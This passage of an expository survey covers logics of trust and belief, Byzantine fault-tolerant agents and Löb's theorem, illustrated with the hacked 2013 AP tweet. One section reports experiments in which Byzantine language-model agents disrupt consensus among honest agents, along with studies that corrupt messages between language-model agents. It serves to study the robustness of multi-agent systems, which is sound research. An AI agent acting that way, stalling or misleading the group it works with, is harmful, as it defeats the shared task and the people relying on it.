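The axiom also covers the trader's own beliefs. As long as the trader trusts the tweet and has consistent beliefs, they cannot believe that it has misled them. But a second trader who relies on other data can believe that everyone who trusted the tweet is wrong.

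The Commutativity axiom connects beliefs before and after publication. Writing [Y]φ for "φ is true after the data Y become public", it is

[Y]B⟨X,T⟩φ ↔ B⟨X∪Y,T⟩[Y]φ.

We can work out what someone with data X will believe once Y is public by asking what someone who already had both X and Y would believe about the situation after publication. For instance, the public will expect a decline after the tweet if and only if a person who has read the tweet in advance and trusts it believes that a decline will be coming once it is out.

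The right-hand side must be [Y]φ instead of φ because publication can change whether a sentence is true. "The AP has tweeted about explosions that did not happen" is false at w₂ before publication and true afterwards. "Share prices are about to fall" could be another example, since the tweet caused the fall. A trader who sold because of the tweet may have been right about prices despite being wrong about the White House.

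Under another axiom, Monotonicity, having or trusting more data never removes a belief. Together with Commutativity, this implies that a trader who believes there were explosions will keep believing it, whatever anyone publishes next, unless the trader changes which data to trust. A denial from the White House is therefore not enough to correct the trader's mistake. Beliefs about what others believe, or about what has been published, can change even if the trader continues to trust the same data.

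### When trust leads to contradictory beliefs

Shortly after the tweet, the White House press secretary, Jay Carney, told reporters that the president was fine and there had been no explosions. We can add his statement to the model as a second piece of data, which is trustworthy at w₂ but not at w₃. Once the tweet and the statement are both public, only w₂ and w₃ are left, and what a trader believes depends on which data the trader trusts.

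| Trusted data | Worlds left | Belief about the White House |
|---|---|---|
| The tweet | w₃ | It has been attacked |
| Carney's statement | w₂ | It is safe |
| Neither | w₂ and w₃ | None |
| Both | None | It has been attacked and it is safe |

In the last row the trader believes everything, as Sally did when she deleted her only world. Trusting a single source can have the same effect. A reporter standing outside the undamaged White House can rule out w₃ by looking, so if the reporter also trusts the tweet, no world remains and the reporter believes everything too.

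Jiang and colleagues say that in such cases the set of trusted data has to change, but they leave the method for changing it outside their logic. They want to separate what to trust from what to believe given that trust. This makes the logic simpler, and a program can check in polynomial time whether a formula is true in a finite model. But the logic leaves out the most important step in the market's recovery, when traders stopped trusting the tweet.

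### Trust in reliability

A tweet has no beliefs, but a speaker does, and a hearer can trust a speaker without sharing all of the speaker's beliefs. Liau's logic BIT, named after belief, information and trust, describes a hearer who accepts what a speaker says on a particular question. Its journal version is *Belief, information acquisition, and trust in multi-agent systems* (2003). Alongside KD45 belief, it has two operators. Iᵢⱼφ means that j has informed i that φ, and Tᵢⱼφ means that i trusts j's judgement on φ. The central axiom is

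(BᵢIᵢⱼφ ∧ Tᵢⱼφ) → Bᵢφ.

If i believes that j told it φ, and i trusts j on φ, then i believes φ. So if i believes that j told it φ, but i does not believe φ, then i does not trust j on φ.

*Inferring Trust* (Dastani, Herzig and colleagues, 2005) points out that this kind of trust doesn't require i to believe that j is sincere or competent. An optional axiom called cautious trust adds both requirements, so i must believe that j believes φ if j says φ (sincerity) and that φ is true if j believes it (competence).

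Traders who saw the tweet believed that the AP had told them about two explosions. They trusted the AP on such matters, so they believed that the explosions had happened. The AP had not told them anything, but the central axiom still applies because it depends on whether traders believe the AP told them, not on whether it did. The AP was neither insincere nor mistaken, and a trader could have been right to trust it.

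Another optional axiom, the "ideal environment" assumption, would exclude this case. Under it, i believes j has informed it of φ if and only if j has done so, which rules out impersonation. A modeller could keep the axiom by treating the Twitter account, not the agency, as the speaker. The traders would then be right about who had spoken, and their mistake would be trusting the account.

BIT also has an optional axiom of symmetric trust:

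Tᵢⱼφ → Tᵢⱼ¬φ.

If i trusts j on φ, it also trusts j on the negation of φ. This suits someone who doesn't know what the answer will be, such as an editor who phones the White House to ask whether there has been an explosion and should be ready to accept either answer. It is less suitable when the speaker has something to gain. A buyer could sensibly believe a fruit seller who admits that the plums are old, yet doubt the seller's claim that they are fresh.

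BIT does not allow a single speaker to inform i of both φ and ¬φ, so symmetric trust in one speaker does not make i believe both. But suppose i believes that one speaker, j, told it φ and another, k, told it ¬φ. If i trusted j on φ and k on ¬φ, then by the central axiom i would believe both φ and ¬φ, which axiom D rules out. So i can trust at most one of them on this question.

### Two sincere witnesses who disagree

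Suppose a detective interviews two witnesses to a robbery. Ann says the robber had a gun (p), and Ben says the robber did not. In BIT, the detective cannot trust both, but it would be strange to conclude that one of them must be lying, since one may have had a poor view.

Leturc and Bonnet (2018), in *A Normal Modal Logic for Trust in the Sincerity*, describe a weaker kind of trust that fits this case. They write Tˢᵢⱼφ when i trusts in j's sincerity about φ, and their main axiom is

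Tˢᵢⱼφ → BᵢBⱼφ.

The detective who trusts Ann's sincerity comes to believe that Ann believes there was a gun. If the detective also trusts Ben's sincerity, the detective comes to believe that Ben believes there was no gun. These two beliefs are consistent, and neither implies that there was a gun or that there wasn't. The detective could even be sure that there was none and still think Ann sincere.

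The detective cannot trust Ann's sincerity about both p and ¬p. Leturc and Bonnet give the example of police officers who trust witnesses only as long as their evidence contains no contradictions. The table compares the two logics.

| Case | Trust in reliability (basic BIT) | Trust in sincerity |
|---|---|---|
| i is told p by a speaker it trusts on p | i believes p | i believes that the speaker believes p |
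| Two speakers contradict each other | i can trust at most one on the point | i can trust both |
| i trusts one speaker on p and on ¬p | Possible | Impossible |
| i believes ¬p and is told p | i does not trust the speaker on p | i can still trust the speaker |

The ban on trusting contradictory statements is too strict when the speaker learns something between statements, like the fruit seller with the corrected harvest record. The logic has no operators for time, so it cannot express the difference between this case and a contradiction within one interview.

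It also has no operator for what Ann says. Leturc and Bonnet assume that the trusting agent has already received the relevant information, but they make trust closed under logical consequence. So if the detective trusts Ann's sincerity about p, the detective must also trust her sincerity about everything that follows from p, including sentences she never said. Liau rejects the corresponding principle for trust in reliability. Leturc and Bonnet defend closure on the grounds that we can assume artificial agents are rational, which is less convincing for human witnesses.

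A trader who trusted the AP's sincerity but not its competence would have been only partly protected from the hacked tweet. The trader would not have had to conclude that there had been explosions, but would still have believed, falsely, that the AP believed there had been.

### Why trust does not pass along a chain

Suppose Ann tells the detective that she trusts Carl's sincerity about p, and the detective trusts Ann's sincerity about this. Leturc and Bonnet prove that the detective then believes that Ann believes that Carl believes p. It doesn't follow that the detective trusts Carl's sincerity, because Ann may be sincere and still be wrong about him.

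1. The detective trusts Ann's sincerity, so the detective believes that Ann believes that she trusts Carl.
2. In this logic, agents are never wrong about whom they trust. The detective therefore believes that Ann does trust Carl.
3. Anyone who trusts Carl's sincerity about p believes that he believes p. So the detective believes that Ann believes that Carl believes p.

Each extra person in the chain adds another "believes that". To remove one person's "believes that", the detective would have to assume that this person is right about the next. Trusting that people are sincere does not justify that assumption.

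BIT has an optional axiom, transferability, that passes trust along a chain. If i believes that j trusts k on φ, then i also trusts k on φ. This might be reasonable when j is an expert at judging sources, but it would also let one careless agent spread misplaced trust to everyone else. For example, a reader could have taken the 4,000 retweets of the AP message as a sign that thousands of people trusted the report, though the retweets all had the same origin and so were not independent sources.

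### From trust to beliefs and from beliefs to trust

In the logic of Jiang and colleagues, trust determines what an agent believes. Perrotin, Galimullin and colleagues, in *Public Group Announcements and Trust in Doxastic Logic*, also let an agent's existing beliefs determine whom it continues to trust. Each agent has a list of agents whom it trusts to be right and a belief base, which can contain only basic facts, their negations and beliefs about these. Their logic assumes that everyone is sincere.

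When several agents speak at once, a hearer first looks for conflicts between statements it would accept on trust. If its own beliefs support one side, it stops trusting the speakers on the other, and if they support neither, it stops trusting the speakers on both. It then updates its beliefs, giving new information priority over old. Perrotin and colleagues illustrate this with an agent a that believes p and trusts b, c and d but not e.

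| Announcements | Agents whom a stops trusting | Resulting belief |
|---|---|---|
| b: "d believes p"; c: "not p" | c | p |
| b: "q"; c: "not q" | b and c | None about q |
| c: "not p"; e: "p" | None | Not p |

In the first case, a trusts both b and d, so b's statement supports p. In the last case, a disregards e and accepts what c says, even though a previously believed the opposite.

This rule fills the gap that Jiang and colleagues leave, but its results depend on timing. Suppose a trader trusts both the AP and Carney and initially believes that the White House is safe. If the tweet and Carney's denial arrive together, the trader stops trusting the AP. If the tweet comes first, the trader accepts it because there is no rival announcement, then accepts the denial when it arrives on its own. The trader ends up with the right belief about the White House but still trusts the AP, so a second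 false tweet would deceive the trader just as the first did.

Judging speakers by one's own beliefs can also entrench a mistake. If the trader wrongly believed there had been an attack before hearing the two statements together, the trader would stop trusting Carney instead, and permanently, because agents in this logic can lose trust but never regain it. Perrotin and colleagues leave out ways of gaining trust because deciding what should count as a reason for more trust is harder than spotting a contradiction.

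Dastani and colleagues propose one such reason. In their example, an investor wants to know the interest rate and has found three web services that might provide it. The investor first asks each service for the exchange rate between the euro and the dollar, which the investor already knows. The investor stops trusting any service that gives the wrong rate. If a service gives the right rate, the investor trusts it on financial information in general, and therefore believes what it reports about interest rates.

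Dastani and colleagues assume that the services are not trying to win trust in order to abuse it later. A dishonest service could pass the test by answering the first question correctly. Testing would not have protected readers from the hackers either, because the agency itself had written the AP account's earlier reports, and their accuracy was not good evidence about what someone else would post from the account.

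### Trust as a basis for action

A trading program can sell as if the report about the White House were true without having a settled view on it. *Support + Belief = Decision Trust* (Aldini, Ciabattoni and colleagues, 2024) defines a kind of trust that fits this case. In its logic, SBTrust, an agent trusts ψ on the basis of φ if it believes φ and believes that φ supports ψ. Here, φ supports ψ if ψ is true in the most likely situations where φ is true.

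Let φ be "the AP's account has reported explosions" and ψ be "there have been explosions". A trader could correctly believe that the report had appeared and that such reports are most likely true, and would then trust ψ on the basis of φ. But ψ was false, because this was one of the unlikely situations in which such a report is wrong. In SBTrust, φ and "φ supports ψ" do not together imply ψ, so a trader can rely on ψ without believing it. The trader can therefore misplace trust without holding any false belief, whereas in the three-world model the trader is already mistaken before the tweet appears.

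More information can remove this kind of support. In one of Aldini and colleagues' examples, a customer who receives a defective item has reason to think the seller unreliable, but no longer has to think so after getting a refund. Similarly, a trader might rely on the AP's tweet alone, but not after learning that no other agency has reported an explosion.

*A Trust Extension of L-DINF for Explainable Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Costantini and Pitoni, 2026) uses trust to decide how much freedom an agent has. L-DINF is a logic of agents that reason and act in groups, and the extension gives each agent one of five trust levels, from very low to very high. A separate authority sets two thresholds for each critical action. An agent at or above the upper threshold may act alone, one at or below the lower threshold is not allowed to act, and one in between must delegate.

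In Costantini and Pitoni's example, a junior security analyst concludes that a computer has been compromised and wants to isolate it from the network. The analyst has medium trust, but the action requires very high trust, so the analyst must delegate it to a senior colleague. The colleague instead restricts the computer's network access, which is less disruptive. If the authority raised the lower threshold from low to medium, the system would block the analyst altogether. These thresholds govern actions, and Costantini and Pitoni leave using trust to determine which information an agent accepts for future work.

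A trading firm could use a similar rule and have its program pass large sell orders to a person after alarming news. In April 2013, a ten-minute delay would have given AP employees time to disclose the breach. If there had been a real attack, the same delay could have left the firm selling at a much lower price.

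## Byzantine agents and what a possibly false message conveys

Designers of fault-tolerant computer networks often can't find out whether a particular computer is faulty. They assume only that at most f of the n computers are, and ask what the working computers can still learn from messages.

Computer scientists call an agent Byzantine if its faults can take any form. The term comes from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease about generals who must agree on a plan although some may be traitors. *Causality and Epistemic Reasoning in Byzantine Multi-Agent Systems* (Kuznets, Prosperi and colleagues, 2019) describes such agents in a logic of knowledge. A Byzantine agent can send any message, break its protocol (the rules for what it should do next) and remember events that never happened.

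A Byzantine agent can do one thing and record another. A computer might send "the valve opened" while its log records that it sent "the valve stayed shut". Its message doesn't match its belief, yet it is neither lying nor wrong about what it believes. The framework treats deliberate lies as a kind of fault, so it does not distinguish a lying agent from a malfunctioning one.

### Knowledge from a local state

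Suppose four computers monitor a valve, and at most one is faulty (n = 4, f = 1). Let p be "the valve opened at noon". Each computer's local state is its log of everything it has observed, done and received. A run is one possible history of the whole network.

Kuznets and colleagues define knowledge much as Wooldridge does, but over all possible runs. Computer 1 knows p if p is true at every point in those runs where its log is the same as it is now.

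This is S5 knowledge, so it is never false. The framework allows for error by permitting fake entries in the log. If the log has an entry recording that the valve opened, but that entry could be fake, computer 1 does not know that the valve opened, even if it did.

### The brain in a vat

Philosophers use the story of a brain in a vat, which receives only false experiences, to ask whether anyone can know about the outside world. Schlögl, Schmid and Kuznets (2020), in *The Persistence of False Memory*, prove that agents who might be Byzantine are always in this position:

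1. Take any run and any moment in it, and look at computer 1's log.
2. Build a second run from the same starting point. Replace everything computer 1 really observed with a fake event that leaves the same entry. Replace everything it did with a fault in which it does nothing but records the action.
3. Leave the other computers idle throughout the second run.
4. Computer 1 has the same log in both runs, but nothing in the log happened in the second. So in the first run it does not know that any of it happened.

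The second run contains only one faulty computer, so assuming f = 1 does not exclude it. The run also shows that computer 1 can never know that it is itself correct, or that another computer is faulty. If the number of faults is unbounded, computer 1 cannot know that another computer is correct either.

Perfectly synchronised clocks don't help, and neither does reliable communication in which every message arrives in the round it was sent, though the proof then needs a change. If computer 1 actually sent the wrong messages from the first run in the second run too, they would reach the others, so in the second run it must only imagine sending them.

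An agent can sometimes know that it is faulty. If its log contains an action that its protocol did not allow at that point, then either it broke the protocol or the log entry is false, and both are faults.

### Belief on condition of being correct

This seems to be a serious problem for anyone programming the network. By a principle due to Yoram Moses, an agent that may act only when φ is true must know φ before it acts. A computer that may raise an alarm only if the valve has opened could therefore never raise it, because it could never know that the valve had opened.

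The remedy, which Moses proposed in 1988, is to replace knowledge with a kind of belief:

Bᵢφ = Kᵢ(correctᵢ → φ).

An agent believes φ if it knows that φ is true provided that the agent is correct. This means φ must be true at every moment when the agent has the same log and is correct. The brain-in-a-vat run is excluded because the agent is faulty there. So if computer 1's log contains a record that the valve opened, computer 1 believes that it opened.

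Only a faulty agent can have false beliefs, because the condition in the definition holds for every correct agent. As Kuznets (2024) explains in *Communication Modalities*, a designer can therefore tell each agent to act on its beliefs. Correct agents will then act only when they should, and faulty ones might have ignored their instructions anyway.

Every agent also believes that it is correct, since Bᵢcorrectᵢ means only that the agent knows that if it is correct, then it is correct. Löb's theorem concerns a less trivial form of self-trust. Both introspection axioms hold for this notion of belief, but axiom D can fail. An agent that knows it is faulty is correct at none of the moments it considers possible, so it believes every statement, including contradictions.

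### Hope as the content of a message

Suppose computer 2 sends computer 1 the message p. Under FIPA's standard, computer 1 could conclude that computer 2 believes p. In a Byzantine network, only correct senders have to meet that condition. A faulty computer could have sent p whatever it believed. Kuznets combines the two cases in an operator called hope:

Hᵢφ = correctᵢ → Bᵢφ.

A message φ from agent i conveys only that if i is correct, then i believes φ. This conditional is written Hᵢφ and called hope. As the name suggests, hope is weaker than belief, in that Bᵢφ implies Hᵢφ, but it doesn't require anyone to want φ to be true.

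Computer 1 may have a false record of receiving the message, so it does not know H₂p. Schlögl and Schmid (2023) prove in *A Sufficient Condition for Gaining Belief in Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Distributed Systems* that it does believe H₂p, as long as p stays true once it is true. This condition covers "The valve opened at noon" but not "The valve is open", which could be out of date when the message arrives.

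Computer 2 conveys the same information if it says "I believe p" instead of "p". The message "I believe p" conveys H₂B₂p, which means that if computer 2 is correct, it believes that it believes p. By the definition of belief, a correct agent believes that it believes p exactly when it believes p, so H₂B₂p is equivalent to H₂p. In KD45, "I believe p" can be faithful while p is false. Here, "correct" covers accuracy, self-knowledge and sincerity, so both the sender's belief and p follow from "I believe p" if the sender is correct. Neither follows if it is faulty.

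### Why f + 1 senders establish a message

Suppose computers 2 and 3 both send p to computer 1.

1. The messages convey H₂p and H₃p.
2. At most one computer is faulty, so computer 2 or computer 3 is correct.
3. Whichever is correct believes p, and a correct agent's beliefs are true. So p is true.

Computer 1 does not need to know which of them is correct. In general, if at most f agents are faulty and f + 1 different agents send φ, then φ is true. Kuznets and colleagues call the need for f + 1 confirmations a "folklore result". The receiver then believes φ but does not know it, because it could have imagined all the messages.

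The table shows what computer 1 can conclude if it is correct and did not observe the valve itself.

| Messages to computer 1 | Faults needed for p to be false | Does it believe p? |
|---|---|---|
| Computer 2: "p" | 1 | No |
| Computer 2: "p", ten times | 1 | No |
| Computer 2: "p"; computer 3: "computer 2 told me p" | 1 | No |
| Computers 2 and 3: "p" | 2 | Yes |
| Computers 2 and 3: "p"; computer 4: "not p" | 2 | Yes, and it believes computer 4 is faulty |

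Ten copies of a message from computer 2 convey no more than one, because the first already conveys H₂p and a single fault in computer 2 would explain them all. A relayed message can be false for the same reason, since computer 3 may accurately report what a faulty computer 2 sent. The retweets of the hacked AP report would likewise count together as at most one sender.

Schlögl and Schmid extend the rule to messages that pass through several agents. The receiver needs f + 1 chains with no agent in common. If it already believes that some agents are faulty, it ignores chains that contain them and needs one fewer chain for each of those agents. In the last row of the table, computer 1 has identified the only faulty computer, so from then on it can believe any single message from computer 2 or 3.

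A receiver can also use the rule to learn that it is faulty. Suppose computer 1's log records an observation that the valve stayed shut at noon, and computers 2 and 3 both send p. If computer 1 were correct, the other two would both be faulty, which the bound rules out. So computer 1 knows that it is faulty.

### "I am correct" and "I am faulty"

Agents can also send messages about their own condition. What these convey follows from the definitions. For "I am correct", the content is

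Hᵢcorrectᵢ = correctᵢ → Kᵢ(correctᵢ → correctᵢ).

The part in brackets is a tautology, which every agent knows, so the whole formula is true at every world and the message rules nothing out. Receiving it from f + 1 agents doesn't help either, because each agent is talking about itself.

For "I am faulty", the content is

Hᵢ¬correctᵢ = correctᵢ → Kᵢ(correctᵢ → ¬correctᵢ).

The part in brackets now reduces to the claim that i is not correct. So if i is correct, it knows that it is not correct. A correct agent cannot know this, because whatever is known is true, so i must be faulty. One sender is enough to establish this, whatever f is. A message containing a contradiction, such as "the valve opened and did not open", also proves that its sender is faulty.

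Schlögl and Schmid use this asymmetry in a procedure for identifying faulty agents. An agent can add another to its list of faulty agents if the other says it is faulty or sends a message no correct agent could send, such as an account of its history that contradicts an earlier one. To add an agent based on what others report, it needs enough separate chains. In the valve example, if computer 4 says "I am faulty" and computer 2 says p, computer 1 can believe p, because computer 4 is the only faulty computer.

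The message "I am faulty" is accurate whoever sends it, but it may not be faithful to what the sender believes. An agent believes that it is faulty only if it knows this, for instance from its log. A computer that sends messages at random could send this one while believing itself to be correct.

A message about another agent's correctness does have content. If computer 3 says "computer 2 is correct", the message conveys that computer 3, if correct, believes that computer 2 is correct. But computer 3 will seldom have grounds to send it, since an agent can become faulty without leaving a trace in another agent's log.

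### Speakers of more than two kinds

Hope divides speakers into those who send only what they believe and those who may send anything. Kuznets generalises it to an operator called creed, for speakers of any number of types. For each type S that speaker a might belong to, a message φ conveys

Sₐ → Kₐf(φ),

where f(φ) is the strongest condition that, as far as the listener knows, a speaker of type S must meet before saying φ. The full content of the message combines these statements for all the types. For a correct agent, f(φ) is correctₐ → φ. For a Byzantine agent it is a condition that always holds. Together these give hope.

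Kuznets illustrates creed with one of Raymond Smullyan's puzzles, about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Islander a says of himself and b, "At least one of us two is a knave." If a were a knave, his statement would be false, so both would be knights, which is a contradiction. So a is a knight, his statement is true, and b is the knave.

A listener learns nothing from "I am a knight", since both knights and knaves can say it, just as a computer learns nothing from the message "I am correct". No islander can say "I am a knave", because a knight would be lying and a knave would be telling the truth. A Byzantine agent, however, can say "I am faulty", because its faults do not force it to say false things. Its statements are therefore less informative than a knave's, which a listener can negate to get the truth.

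To use creed, the listener must know which types are possible and how each one speaks. This is a demanding requirement outside a puzzle. Kuznets describes the research as in its initial stages.

### Repair and recovery

The f + 1 rule tolerates faulty agents but doesn't repair them, and it guarantees nothing if more than f agents fail. Some critical systems therefore also try to detect faulty agents, repair them and bring them back. *A Logic for Repair and State Recovery in Byzantine Fault-tolerant Multi-agent Systems* (van Ditmarsch, Fruzsa and colleagues, 2024) describes such repairs as changes to a Kripke model.

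In these models, each agent has hope arrows that link worlds it cannot tell apart and in which it is correct. No hope arrows leave a world where the agent is faulty, so there it "hopes" even for a contradiction, and the logic defines being faulty as hoping for a contradiction. A repair gives each agent a formula and redraws its hope arrows so that the agent is correct in exactly those worlds where the formula was true before the repair.

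For self-repair, the formula is "the agent is correct, or it knows that it is faulty". The first half ensures the repair does not break a correct agent. Agents can't know that others are faulty, so they have to rely on belief to repair one another. If f + 1 agents believe that computer 4 is faulty, at least one of them is correct, so computer 4 is faulty. Repairing it reduces the maximum number of faulty agents from f to f − 1.

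Van Ditmarsch and colleagues also consider a fail-safe version, in which an agent is correct afterwards only if it previously knew that it was faulty. No agent in a Byzantine network can know that it is correct, so the rule shuts down every agent that has not found its own fault.

A repaired computer may still have false entries in its log. Recovery therefore needs a second kind of change, which alters facts, such as deleting the record of a step the computer carried out by mistake. Engineers can use the logic to check whether a planned repair would have the right result, but not to work out how to carry it out.

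### When faults share a cause

All of this depends on the bound f. The rule does not require faults to be independent, but independence is often the reason to expect the bound to hold. Suppose each of the four computers has a 1% chance of being faulty. If the faults are independent, the chance that two or more are faulty is about 0.06%. If all four run the same program, and the 1% is the chance that it has a bug, that chance rises to 1%. The shared bug may also make them all send the same false message, which an agent following the f + 1 rule would accept as true.

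Language models often share errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a 2026 benchmark paper, reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of questions at least one model was right.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measures the problem for rough numerical estimates. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.591, so 30 estimates from different models were worth about 1.65 independent ones. Thirty estimates from a single model were typically worth only about 1.1. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) finds a similar loss in panels of language models that grade text.

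Adding more models does not remove the errors they share. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that if voters are independent apart from some shared factor, then as their number grows, the chance that the majority is wrong approaches the chance that this factor leaves each voter less than 50% likely to be right. If the models' training does this on 5% of questions, a majority vote of even a million models will get about 5% of questions wrong.

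The route that information takes also matters. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) reports experiments that corrupted messages between language-model agents. Changing the structure of the workflow recovered between 19.3% and 27.0% of the failures, while changing the model recovered at most 4.5%. Agents could recover while they still had one unaffected source, but not when the same fault had reached every source. Schlögl and Schmid require chains with no agent in common for the same reason.

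One response is to estimate how many votes to require instead of assuming a bound. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) does this with votes from 28 language models on four tasks. Its estimates allow for shared errors and for the different harms of accepting a false claim and rejecting a true one.

### Agreement among language models

Other experiments test whether language models can reach agreement when some of the agents are faulty. In classical theory, a suitable algorithm can guarantee agreement in a fully connected, synchronous network if n is at least 3f + 1. This is more agents than the f + 1 rule requires, because all the correct agents must settle on the same value.

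In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each honest agent a starting number between 0 and 50. No agent had a reason to prefer one number to another. In every round, each agent proposed a number with a justification, saw the others' proposals and voted on whether to stop. A run ended when two-thirds of all agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. It counted as a valid consensus if all the honest agents held the same number and one of them had started with it.

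The table shows the results of 600 runs without any Byzantine agents.

| Runs | Valid consensus (%) |
|---|---|
| All | 41.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, told that Byzantine agents might be present | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, not told this | 75.4 |
| Groups of 4 | 46.6 |
| Groups of 16 | 33.3 |

Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four Byzantine agents to eight honest Qwen3-14B agents, running each setup 25 times. Even one Byzantine agent made valid consensus much rarer. The Byzantine agents mostly kept the group from settling on any number, and hardly ever got it to settle on a wrong one.

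These groups met the classical condition with one, two or three Byzantine agents. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) likewise finds that language models can fail to agree under conditions well within the range where a suitable algorithm would succeed. These failures are consistent with the theory, which assumes that correct agents follow such an algorithm. Berdoz and colleagues gave their honest agents only a prompt to look at what most agents were proposing and help the group agree.

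The voting rule also made stalling easy, because with four Byzantine agents among twelve, a run could end without their votes only if all eight honest agents voted to stop. Both models are small, so the percentages are a poor guide to what the best current models would do.

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, reach a more optimistic conclusion. They connected seven agents in different networks and made up to six of them "malicious" by giving them a weaker model, for example GPT-3.5-turbo instead of GPT-4o-mini. Each task had ten questions, chosen because strong models usually answered them correctly and weak ones often didn't. The table shows results with six weak agents, as percentages.

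| Task and network | Agents right at first | Agents right at the end | Group answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, all connected | 62.86 | 81.43 | 90 |
| Maths, chain | 62.86 | 68.57 | 70 |
| Safety, all connected | 27.14 | 74.29 | 80 |
| Safety, chain | 22.86 | 45.71 | 20 |
| Safety, star with a weak agent at the centre | 22.86 | 34.29 | 10 |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that language models often exceed the classical limit that fewer than a third of agents may be faulty. But that limit applies when faulty agents may do anything, and the faulty agents here were only less capable. In the first row, an average of 4.4 of the seven agents were right before exchanging any messages, so more than half of the supposedly malicious ones must have answered correctly. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) also uses weak models as its faulty agents, but calls them non-adversarial.

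Zheng and colleagues also weighted each answer by the agent's confidence. When agents stated their own confidence, accuracy on the safety task rose only from 25.71% to 30% with all agents connected, and fell from 17.14% to 4.29% with a weak agent at the centre of a star. When a separate program estimated confidence from each model's internal activity, accuracy with all agents connected rose from 14.29% to 100% on both tasks. A Byzantine agent could defeat the first method by always claiming to be certain. The second method doesn't rely on agents' statements about themselves but, unlike the f + 1 rule, it needs access to the inside of every model.

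## Löb's theorem and agents that vouch for their own beliefs

The message "I am correct" conveys nothing in a Byzantine network, but an agent can also vouch for itself on a particular proposition p by saying "If I believe p, then p is true" (Bp → p). An agent that believes this statement trusts itself on p, and in KD45 every agent trusts itself on every proposition.

To see why, take any sentence p. If the agent believes p, it also believes the weaker claim "if I believe p, then p is true". If it does not believe p, axiom 5 ensures that it believes it doesn't. It then also believes the claim, because an "if … then" sentence with a false first part counts as true. So B(Bp → p) holds in both cases.

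This belief can be false. In the lamp model, the agent at w wrongly believes that the lamp is on. It also wrongly believes that if it believes the lamp is on, then the lamp is on. A KD45 agent can never believe, of any particular sentence, that it believes that sentence mistakenly.

### Smullyan's reasoners

In *Forever Undecided* (1987), the logician Raymond Smullyan calls agents that trust themselves on everything "conceited" and has them visit an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie.

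Suppose a native tells a visitor, "You will never believe that I am a knight." She believes the rules of the island, so she believes that he is a knight if and only if she never believes he is. If she is conceited, she reasons as follows:

1. Suppose he is a knave. Then his statement is false, so I will believe that he is a knight.
2. Whatever I believe is true, so he is a knight, which contradicts the supposition.
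3. Therefore he is a knight.

She now believes what he said she never would, so he is a knave. Her assumption that she is never wrong has led her into a mistake, because she could not have taken step 2 without that assumption.

She will also reason that, since a knight said so, she does not believe he is a knight. Smullyan calls a reasoner "peculiar" if it believes something and also believes that it does not believe it. He sorts reasoners into types of increasing self-awareness. The table shows what happens when reasoners of three of these types hear the native's statement, believe the rules and hold a certain belief about themselves.

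| Type | Abilities | Belief about itself | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Believes all truths of propositional logic and draws every consequence of its beliefs | "I am never wrong" | It becomes peculiar |
| 3 | Also believes that it draws these consequences, and has positive introspection | "I am never peculiar" | Its beliefs become inconsistent |
| 4 | Also believes that it has positive introspection | "I am consistent" | Its beliefs become inconsistent |

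The last row corresponds to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, with "proves" in place of "believes": a consistent formal system of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. A KD45 agent is of type 4 and believes that it is consistent, so it seems to risk becoming inconsistent here, but a visitor can avoid this by refusing to believe the rules of the island. Arithmetic has no similar option, because it can prove that certain sentences are true if and only if it does not prove them.

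### Deriving Löb's theorem

In another of Smullyan's stories, a visitor hopes that the island's baths will cure her rheumatism. She trusts her doctor, who has told her that the cure will work if she believes it will. A native then says, "If you ever believe that I'm a knight, then the cure will work."

Let p be "the cure will work" and ψ be "the native is a knight". The visitor believes Bp → p because of her doctor, and she believes

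ψ ↔ (Bψ → p)

because of the native and the rules of the island. She is of type 4, and she reasons:

1. Suppose I come to believe ψ. Then I will also believe the equivalent sentence Bψ → p.
2. By positive introspection, I will also believe Bψ.
3. From these two beliefs I will infer p. So if I believe ψ, I will believe p.
4. If I believe p, then p is true. So if I believe ψ, then p is true.
5. Step 4 is the sentence Bψ → p, which is equivalent to ψ. So ψ is true.
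6. I now believe ψ, so by step 4, p is true.

She has come to believe that the cure will work, though neither the doctor nor the native told her that it would. If the doctor was right, it will. But the derivation doesn't depend on what p is about. If p were "the marble is in the basket", an agent who trusted itself on p and had a suitable ψ would come to believe p without looking in the basket. In symbols,

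B(Bp → p) → Bp.

This is Löb's theorem stated for belief, and ψ is called a Löb sentence. The derivation also needs axioms K and 4, and an agent that believes every theorem of its own logic.

Martin Löb proved the original version for proofs in arithmetic in 1955. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* explains, everything that Peano Arithmetic (a standard formal theory of the whole numbers) proves is true. But the theory can prove "if p is provable, then p" only when it can already prove p.

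The logician Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence equivalent to its own provability is true and provable or false and unprovable. Löb's theorem answered his question by showing that the sentence is true and provable. The equivalence lets arithmetic prove that if the sentence is provable, then it is true, and by the theorem, arithmetic can therefore prove the sentence itself.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) infers from Löb's theorem that a proof system can trust itself on a statement only when it can already prove it. Researchers who study how AI systems could reason about themselves call this the Löbian obstacle. According to the forum post *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff showed that the obstacle extends to trust in other agents, because an agent needs a strictly stronger reasoning system than another agent's to prove that the other's conclusions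 will be true.

### The conflict with consistency

Peano Arithmetic stays consistent because it does not prove every sentence of the form "if p is provable, then p". A KD45 agent believes every sentence of the form "if I believe p, then p", so if it had a Löb sentence for every p, it would believe every p. The case where p is ⊥, a self-contradictory sentence such as "the lamp is on and not on", is enough to produce a contradiction.

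1. By axiom D, the agent does not believe ⊥ (¬B⊥).
2. So B⊥ → ⊥ is true by default.
3. Step 2 is a theorem, so the agent believes it: B(B⊥ → ⊥).
4. By Löb's theorem, the agent believes ⊥ (B⊥), which contradicts step 1.

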